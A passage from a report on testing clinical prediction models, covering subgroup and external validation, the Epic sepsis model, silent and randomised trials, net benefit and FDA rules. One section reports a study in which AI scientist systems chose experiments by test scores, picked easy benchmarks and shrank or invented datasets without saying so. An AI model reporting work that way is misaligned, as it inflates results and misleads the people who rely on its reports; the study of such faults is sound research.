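A model can perform well on average but badly for some groups of patients. In *Auto-MD-bench*, agents compared performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid runs. The researchers' own comparison found that in the four tasks on death in intensive care, the oldest third of patients had the lowest AUROC of the three age groups in every valid run. The average gap between the best and worst age groups was between 0.065 and 0.084. The simple baselines had nearly the same gaps, so the agents did not create the problem. The gaps may be partly because age helps a model rank a 30-year-old's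 risk below an 85-year-old's, but helps much less when all the patients are over 75.

The choice of patients can also make a model look better than it is. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 across all hospital visits, but about two-thirds of those visits were by emergency patients who went home and almost never had sepsis. These patients are easy to tell apart from septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. That is the relevant figure for a profile like the sepsis model's, which covers admitted adults.

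Subgroup checks need more patients than developers expect. The sepsis profile allows the share of cases caught in each age group and sex to differ from the overall share by up to 10 percentage points. If the model catches 60% of cases and one age group has 40 of them, chance can move that group's result by about 15 points either way. Reducing this margin of error to 5 points takes about 370 cases in the group. A developer without that many should report the result with its margin of error and not claim the model works equally well for everyone. If the model clearly does worse for a group, the developer can collect more data on that group or exclude it from the intended use.

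Patients from elsewhere are the hardest subgroup, because the developer's data contains none of them. *Auto-MD-bench* includes five tasks where the test patients came from a different study, a later period or another hospital. Each percentage is the share of its score that a model kept on these patients, compared with its score on patients from the same source as the training data.

| Test patients | Simple baseline models | Codex |
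|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, a different study | 0.372 (100%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| Breast cancer, a later period | 0.724 (99%) | 0.745 (103%) |
| Death in intensive care, new hospitals | 0.736 (99%) | 0.751 (100%) |
| Sepsis, a new hospital | 0.199 (52%) | 0.231 (52%) |
| Sepsis, a new hospital that supplied 500 labelled patients | 0.248 (65%) | 0.299 (67%) |

The simple baselines lost about as much as Codex and Autoresearch, so the drop on the sepsis tasks comes mainly from the difference between hospitals, not from the use of an agent. The two research systems, however, kept 8 to 9 percentage points less than the baselines on average. Nothing in the developer's own data distinguishes the three tasks where models held up at the other hospital from the two where they did not, so only a test at that hospital can show whether a model works there.

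### How AI scientist systems choose what to report

An AI scientist system also decides which datasets to use, which measure to report and which experiment to write up. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested these decisions in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. The system has to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. Because the researchers controlled the data, they knew what an honest result would look like.

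**Choosing benchmarks.** Two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, were asked to pick four datasets from a list of 20 of increasing difficulty with meaningless names, in 1,000 runs for each condition. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its picks evenly when it knew nothing about the datasets. When the list included the best score so far for each dataset, which is higher on easy ones, the share of its picks from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. This gives some support to the worry that an agent would choose a file like the Kaggle stroke table.

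To test for leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model without access to those labels could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test labels, but several scores were still well above these limits, including three of 100% by The AI Scientist v2. This happened because the systems had sometimes cut down the dataset or made up a new one, often to save time, and the finished papers did not always mention it.

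The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers arranged the data so that one looked worse. They found no sign that the systems picked the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first. When one measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with other measures. In a clinical study, a team could ask for calibration and get a different measure.

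The test for selective reporting had the worst result. Each system compares its experiments and decides which one to develop or write up. The researchers took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, and swapped the test scores so that the best experiment had the worst test score. A sound system would ignore the test scores and make the same choice as before.

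| Experiment chosen (200 trials per condition) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced the choice. Once a system uses test scores to choose a model, the test set becomes another validation set, and the chosen model's score is inflated because it was picked from many attempts. A reader of the paper would think the test set had been properly held out.

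These results come from 2025 systems on a toy problem. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) note in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that both were early systems without modern coding agents, so newer ones may well do better. But the fault in the selection step comes from how a system is built as well as from the skill of its language model. Jr. AI Scientist uses a strong coding agent, and its improvement stage makes up to 50 attempts and stops when one beats the baseline. A new method exactly as good as the baseline has about an even chance of passing on the first attempt.

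Luo and colleagues also measured what an outside checker needs to catch such faults. They gave a language model 200 AI-generated projects for each type of fault. Half of the projects had the fault, which in some cases was planted by hand. With only the finished paper, the checker was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the code and the logs of every experiment, it was right 74% of the time, and for leakage its accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. It still raised a false alarm on about 30% of the sound projects, so a person has to review what it flags. The developer should therefore save the code, the full log of attempts and the date on which the test set was first opened, because nobody can reconstruct them from the paper.

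## Testing the model on new patients and in care

Researchers use four kinds of test, usually in the order below, to find out whether a model works at other hospitals and whether it helps patients there. The times are approximate.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | The finished model scores patients from elsewhere | Whether its ranking and its risk estimates hold up | Whether live data reach the model in time, or what staff do with its output | Weeks if another hospital has the records and will share them, otherwise months or years |
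| Silent trial | The model runs on current patients, but staff do not see its output | Accuracy in real conditions, missing inputs, alerts per day | How staff respond | Three months to a year |
| Small supervised use | A few staff see the output, and colleagues check what follows | Whether staff understand it, follow it or overrule it | Whether patients do better, because there are too few of them | Weeks to months |
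| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards get the model | Whether using it changes care or outcomes | Whether the result holds elsewhere, or for a later version | Two to five years |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends the same order, with internal validation first and monitoring last. Each test can reveal a different kind of failure, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out, so a team that gets a good result in one still needs to run the next.

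### Why performance changes between hospitals

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that we should expect a model's results to differ between places because patients differ, measurements differ, and both change over time.

Even good models perform differently on different patients. Researchers tested several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. Every model ranked patients better at the specialist cancer centres, where 26% of the tumours were malignant, than at the other centres, where 10% were. Ranking is also harder when the patients resemble one another. For 104 models of heart and artery disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in data from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar people. The similarity of the trial patients explained about a third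 of the drop.

Measurements differ between hospitals because they own different machines and have different habits. One model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Most of the model's apparent performance therefore came from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them, and much of that would not carry over to a hospital with other scanners. Labels also vary. When seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52.

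The calibration of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, got worse over time. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over the same period, with no steady decline.

A model's performance can vary widely between hospitals, so testing it at one more hospital shows only one of many possible results. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting covid-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the researchers estimated that it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87 at a new site. The number of deaths there could range from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice that number.

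### What an alarm means in a different hospital

A model's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of well patients it doesn't flag. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows how it would do with 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where 20% have the disease, and with 1,000 at a general hospital, where 2% do.

| Share who are ill | Ill patients | True alarms | Well patients | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
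|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 800 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 980 | 98 | 14% |

The model is equally accurate in both places by the usual measures. But two out of three alarms are correct at the clinic and only one in seven at the general hospital, because well patients there far outnumber ill ones. Staff who hear six false alarms for every true one may stop responding.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. When Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at four health systems, the share of alarms that were true was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland (20%) than at the University of Michigan (13%), although sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the model wrongly flagged 4% of stays without sepsis at MetroHealth and 17% in Michigan. The Michigan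 patients came from a single referral centre that treats complicated cases, and sepsis is harder to pick out among people who are already very sick. A hospital therefore cannot work out its alert load from published figures and its own sepsis rate, and has to measure it instead.

### How many patients a validation needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and tested six published models on each. They concluded that a validation needs at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. The usual rule of thumb also calls for at least 100 patients without the outcome.

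A hospital that sees two cases of a disease a week needs 50 weeks to collect 100 new cases to test a model on, however cheap the model was to build. Even then, if the model catches 60 of the 100, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 50% or as high as 70%.

Small samples are even less reliable for checking calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the estimated rate of the outcome ranged from 0 to about 30% across the simulations. A team that ran only one study of this size could, by chance, reject a well-calibrated model or approve a poorly calibrated one.

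They recommend replacing the rule of thumb with a calculation for the model in question:

1. The team estimates how common the outcome will be, how well the model will perform, and how its predicted risks will spread out. The development study is the usual source for these estimates.
2. The team decides how precisely it needs to know each measure of performance.
3. Software works out the number of patients for each measure, and the team uses the largest.

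For the covid-19 model, the software calculated a required sample of 347 patients to estimate the AUROC, 423 to compare total predicted and actual cases, and 949 to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme or too cautious. The study therefore needed 949 patients, about 408 of them with the outcome. The rule of thumb would have required 233 patients, or 466 in its stricter form. Estimating the slope more precisely would have taken 2,137 patients, and Riley and colleagues thought the small gain in precision hard to justify.

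An agent can run this calculation with one line of code. But a small hospital that sees two cases a week would need almost four years to collect 408, so it has to pool its patients with those of other hospitals or use past records. Past records are fine for external validation if they contain everything the model needs. Teams can also run the calculation in reverse to find out how precise the results from an existing dataset would be before they pay for access.

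### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of the Epic sepsis model is a well-known case of a clinical model that spread before outsiders had tested it. Epic Systems developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published their own test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They got an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, on the reasons for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic had in essence "developed the model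 to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians" at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. Singh criticised Epic for choosing a definition that matters less to patients, but did not accuse it of a mistake in its analysis.

The team also examined an alert threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold, the model would have flagged 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that it missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although 60% of those patients still received timely antibiotics. If staff had rechecked a patient each time the score passed 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find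 one who developed sepsis within four hours.

Epic disputed the study. In a reply quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases. The AUROC of 0.63 would not change, because it covers every threshold.

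Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had criticized it for catching only 7% of patients this way. These seem to be the same people, since 183 is about 7% of the roughly 2,550 patients with sepsis. Whether 183 earlier warnings justify alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients depends on how much harm the extra alerts do, which the study did not measure.

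Later work showed that the model's score of 0.63 did not hold at every hospital. Researchers compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that it might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

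Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis and let each health system retrain it on local records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The old version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at all four systems, at every threshold. Between 13% and 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

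Those figures leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught from 60% to about 42%. No model could have given much warning of sepsis that was already present on arrival, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of cases should know about the exclusion.

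Researchers outside Epic took about three years after each release to publish a large test. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 reduced deaths. Epic told them in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Net benefit

The AUROC does not tell a hospital whether it should use a model. A better guide is net benefit, which gives credit for each ill patient the model finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. Riley and colleagues include it among the measures to check whenever a model will guide decisions. The formula is:

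$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

*TP* is the number of true alarms, *FP* the number of false alarms and *N* the number of patients. The threshold *p_t* is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. The last fraction uses that threshold to set the penalty for a false alarm. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary examinations for each ill patient found, so a false alarm subtracts a ninth as much as a true alarm adds.

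Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. With the threshold at 10%, a model finds 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms. Its net benefit is 40/1,000 − 95/1,000 × 1/9, or 0.029. This is as good as finding 29 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms.

Without a model, the hospital could treat everyone as ill. It would find all 50 ill patients but also examine 950 well people, for a net benefit of 50/1,000 − 950/1,000 × 1/9, or −0.056. Treating nobody as ill gives a net benefit of 0. The model is therefore better than either alternative, even though more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

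The same reasoning applies to version 2 of the Epic model at the Tufts hospitals, where Tuttle and colleagues measured about 20 true alerts and 120 false ones per 1,000 stays. The alerts are worth having if the hospital would accept more than six unnecessary examinations to find one case. Examining everyone would find the 13 cases that the alerts missed but add 847 unnecessary examinations, or 65 for each extra case. So using the model is better than examining everyone or no one for any hospital whose limit is between 6 and 65. But when the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, they counted 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital with a limit of ten would keep the model if it counted by stay and reject it if it counted by hour, so it first has to decide which count matches what its nurses will experience.

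Doctors disagree about the right threshold, so researchers usually calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. The thresholds must be real risks, but version 2's scores are not. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

Net benefit counts every ill patient the model flags as a full benefit, even if doctors are already treating that patient, and it is calculated as if staff act on every alarm. Testing these assumptions requires running the model in a working hospital.

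### The silent trial

Dutta and colleagues ran a well-documented silent trial of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. They matched each input to the hospitals' own records and retrained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. The trial ran from 17 March to 31 August 2024 with the model unchanged throughout, and the final analysis covered 198,494 encounters. The researchers calculated in advance how many patients they needed, and checked a random sample of 35 records by hand to confirm that their software was identifying sepsis correctly.

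The model's measured performance depended on the definition of sepsis. With the same scores and patients, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reports, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.85 under the one used for public health statistics. Performance also depended on where the patient was, with an AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

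At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. That is nearly eight false alarms for each true one, about twice the limit in the sample profile for a sepsis model. Before any nurse received an alert, hospital managers could therefore decide whether to raise the threshold, restrict the model to certain wards or abandon it.

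A silent trial also gives cleaner evidence than a test of a model already in use, because the model cannot affect care. A live sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can help make its own prediction appear correct. A correct prediction can also appear wrong if the alert leads to early treatment that prevents the illness. Wong and colleagues collected their data after version 2 had gone live. They found no change in sepsis rates, which is reassuring, but say that silent testing of both versions would have been ideal. It was not possible because the hospitals already depended on the alerts, so the best time for a silent trial is before a hospital first adopts a model.

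*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported accuracy figures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was happening to the patient, and few studied how staff would work with it. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. A group called Project CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader, Associate Professor McCradden, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool, according to mivision.

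Other researchers say that, besides accuracy, a silent trial should record things such as how often an input is missing, how long the model takes to respond, how many patients fall outside its intended use, and whether accuracy differs between groups of patients. Most of this is easy to log, and an agent could write the logging code. Finding out which patients had the disease costs more, since doctors may have to read hundreds of records.

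### A small group of users

Next, a few clinicians use the model on real patients under close supervision. The DECIDE-AI guideline lists what researchers should report at this stage, including the setting, the users, how they worked with the model and any safety problems.

For the sepsis profile, this could mean four weeks of alerts in a hospital with 1,000 stays a month. At about three alerts a day, staff would see roughly 90, about 20 of them for patients who had sepsis. A senior nurse could review every alert the next morning, and the hospital could agree in advance to switch the model off if, for example, it sent alerts to the wrong nurse or a data feed failed. Four weeks would be enough to learn how quickly nurses respond, how often doctors overrule the model and whether they are right to. The hospital would learn almost nothing about survival, because between 7% and 12% of the sepsis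 patients in Wong's study died in hospital, so a group of 20 would include about two deaths with or without the model.

Supervisors also need to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice misled even doctors with AI training. A hospital can't deliberately give staff wrong advice about current patients, so it should use past cases to test for automation bias before staff use the model in care.

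### What randomised trials have found

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether using a model helps. It assigns the model at random, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, including any improvement in care that would have happened anyway. The San Diego sepsis study was not randomised, so it had to estimate that improvement from earlier trends.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is one of the strongest examples of testing a model in care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

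Earlier reports from the trial showed that radiologists in the AI group found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and had 44% less reading work. But a higher detection rate can be misleading, so the main question was how many cancers screening had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

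| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI was not much worse, allowing for at most 20% more interval cancers. It passed narrowly. The best estimate was 12% fewer, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title. The count was lower with AI, 82 compared with 93, but the difference could be due to chance.

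The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have appeared later, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would be overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial does show that a hospital can cut reading work by nearly half without a large rise in missed cancers, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

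The final results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined, and the software had changed by then. The trial used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The top score also decides which women get a second radiologist, so a clinic that upgrades follows a slightly different procedure from the one in the trial, even though the new version seems better.

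An accurate model may also fail to help. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors worked through written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The trial measured reasoning, not health, so it does not rule out a benefit to patients. Newer language models are much stronger than GPT-4, but they will not help if doctors don't know when to trust them.

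*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found that 70 of 86 published trials reported a positive result on their main measure. Researchers probably choose their most promising models for trials, and disappointing trials are less likely to be published. The main measure is also often something other than patients' health. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding small growths. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer.

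### Can every model have a trial?

Trials are too slow and expensive to run for every model. The San Diego study estimated that sepsis deaths fell from 11.4% to 9.5%. By the standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 4,100 sepsis patients in each group. A hospital with 33 cases a month would need about 20 years to enroll them. If agents produce ten sepsis models a year, there will never be enough patients to test them all.

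But most models don't need a trial of their own. *AI as an intervention* recommends learning as much as possible from cheaper evidence first, so that only the best candidates reach a trial. One suggestion is a silent trial that measures something closely linked to the outcome. For sepsis, this could be how many hours before the first antibiotic order the model would have raised an alert. A silent trial can show within months that a model gives no useful warning, and so can't save lives by warning people.

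A hospital that plans to introduce the model one ward at a time can also turn the launch into a trial by choosing the order at random and comparing the wards that have the model with those still waiting. Sánchez cites a study in stroke centres that used this design, called a stepped-wedge trial. This design costs little more than the launch, although a single hospital may have too few patients to detect a change in deaths.

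The objection is much weaker for models in wide use. Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2. If a tenth of them took part and each had 33 sepsis cases a month, they would see the 8,200 patients for the trial in under four months. A real trial would need more patients, because those in the same hospital tend to have similar results. Even so, there are enough patients, and the obstacle is organising the trial across hospitals, which would take longer than running it.

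Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because the next hospital or the next year may be different. They would still find it reassuring if a model did well at tens of varied sites with little difference between them. They recommend that each hospital validate a model locally before using it, then monitor and update it. They don't mean that hospitals should reject every model or treat all models as equally unproven. They also question journals that require "an external validation" with every new model, because a developer can report only the one site where the result was good.

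The amount of local testing should depend on how much a model's results vary between hospitals. If a model has an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87 at 20 hospitals and good calibration at all of them, the next hospital needs only a short check. If the range is 0.63 to 0.87, as for the covid-19 model, the average does not reliably predict how well the model will perform at the next hospital.

The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluators should consider where a model will be used and what happens when it fails. The table is one way to apply that principle.

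| Use | Effect of a wrong output | Testing before routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a summary of a staff meeting | Someone who was there corrects it | A trial run by the people who check it |
| Flagging possible small lung collapses on X-rays that a radiologist also reads | An unnecessary second look, or false reassurance | Local validation and a short silent trial |
| Alerting a nurse to possible sepsis | Unnecessary examinations, or less attention to patients with no alert | Local validation, a silent trial with at least 100 cases, supervised use, and a launch in random order |
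| Replacing one of two radiologists, or deciding without a doctor | A missed disease that nobody else is looking for | A randomised trial of the first such system, then a comparison with the tested version after each upgrade |

The biggest step is between the last two rows. A sepsis alert adds a warning to existing care, while the Swedish screening software removed a radiologist from most readings. When a model replaces a check, its mistakes reach the patient directly, so the evidence has to come before the change. A model can also move down the table without any change to its code. A hospital might introduce a sepsis alert as an extra warning and later cut the nurses' routine sepsis checks because the alert seems to work. It would then rely on the model to find every case, which the earlier tests would not have covered.

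## Finding out which rules apply and what they require

A developer who runs a silent or randomised trial usually does so by choice. To find out what the law requires, a developer has to establish whether the software is a medical device, whether it is exempt, which risk class it is in, what evidence is needed, and what happens when the model changes. The answers depend mostly on the model's intended use and on who will use it. How the code was written matters very little, so a sepsis model that an agent built in an afternoon falls under the same rules as one that took engineers a year.

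### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of that definition. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version only three weeks old. The guidance is not binding, but it is the best available forecast of what the agency will enforce. To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

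1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a stream of readings from a monitor.
2. It works from medical information whose relevance to care is well understood, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

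The condition about images rules out every model that reads images, including the Aachen models for melanoma, wrist fractures and collapsed lungs. It also covers pictures taken for non-medical purposes if software analyses them for a medical one, so a model that looks for signs of stroke in ordinary photographs of faces is a device.

The FDA also lists sepsis alerts as an example of a device, because they give a specific diagnostic output and support an urgent decision. A nurse with minutes to act has no time to check the reasoning behind an alert, and people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine's suggestion.

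Whether the FDA intends to regulate a piece of software can depend on how far ahead it predicts, even when the predictors stay the same. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

The heart example also illustrates the main change of 2026. Software that gave a single recommendation used to fail the condition about judgement. The FDA now applies "enforcement discretion" to such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means the software may still legally be a device, but the agency does not plan to act against it.

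Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describes a softer stance within the same overall approach. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant shift, partly because the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January. Under the new policy, almost nothing changes for a sepsis alert, but a calculator of long-term risk may no longer need clearance.

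The exemption leaves a gap in the oversight of such calculators. Suppose an agent builds a model that uses ordinary record entries to predict which patients with diabetes will need hospital care in the next year. The model could meet all four conditions, and then nobody outside the team would have to review it before doctors used it.

The condition that doctors can check the basis for a recommendation is demanding on paper. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data, the method and the validation results. One of its examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The tool still counts as a device because doctors cannot see which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or what drove each recommendation. But developers judge whether their own software meets the condition, and they don't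 have to send the FDA anything. An AI agent can write a fluent account of even a poor validation in seconds.

Software that advises patients or their carers never qualifies for the exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products.

### Risk class and clearance

American law sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most class I devices need no review before sale. AI devices are nearly always class II. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 that reached the market by 2023, all of them class II.

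Of those 691, 668 came through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and tests show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Another 20 used the De Novo route, for moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate. Their developers had to show safety and effectiveness directly, and each device could then serve as a predicate for later ones. The other three went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

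A team selling the sepsis alert would most likely use 510(k), with the Bayesian Health product or Sepsis ImmunoScore as its predicate. The Bayesian Health application took 13 months. The FDA accepted Sepsis ImmunoScore as the predicate for Bayesian Health's product, although ImmunoScore covers only suspected cases, so a product can count as "equivalent" even when its use is considerably broader than its predicate's.

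A developer does not have to show that patients do better. It has to show that the device performs about as well as the predicate, and often stored records are enough. Several counts show what that has meant in practice:

- Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 AI devices (55.9%) when the FDA cleared them.
- In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 68.6% of devices had a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6% a formal trial. The other 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate.
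- Among the 691 devices, only 323 had a public summary that gave the number of patients tested, and the median was 300. Only 31 described the patients' demographic make-up.

The public summaries are incomplete, so a study missing from one may still exist in the confidential file. But hospitals have only the summary, so they usually cannot compare their own patients with those the model was tested on.

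### Changing a cleared model

A developer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. This rule fits prediction models badly because patients and records systems change over time, so a model often needs retraining to stay accurate. An AI agent can now do that retraining overnight.

In a predetermined change control plan, a developer describes the future changes it wants to make to a device, the tests each new version must pass and the risks of each change. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without applying again. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

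A plan for the sepsis alert might let the developer retrain it once a year on each hospital's last three years of records. The developer would test the new version on at least 100 later cases of sepsis and release it only if it caught at least 60% of them with no more than four false alerts for each true one. Extending the alert to children would fall outside the plan.

The plan should also limit how many versions the developer may test on those 100 cases, because one of many versions can pass by luck.

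### TEMPO, where use comes before authorisation

In one pilot programme, the FDA lets selected devices reach patients before it has authorised them. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes how the programme works alongside ACCESS, a payment model for technology-supported care of chronic disease run by Medicare's innovation centre. The conditions covered include some heart, kidney and metabolic diseases, muscle and joint problems, and behavioural health.

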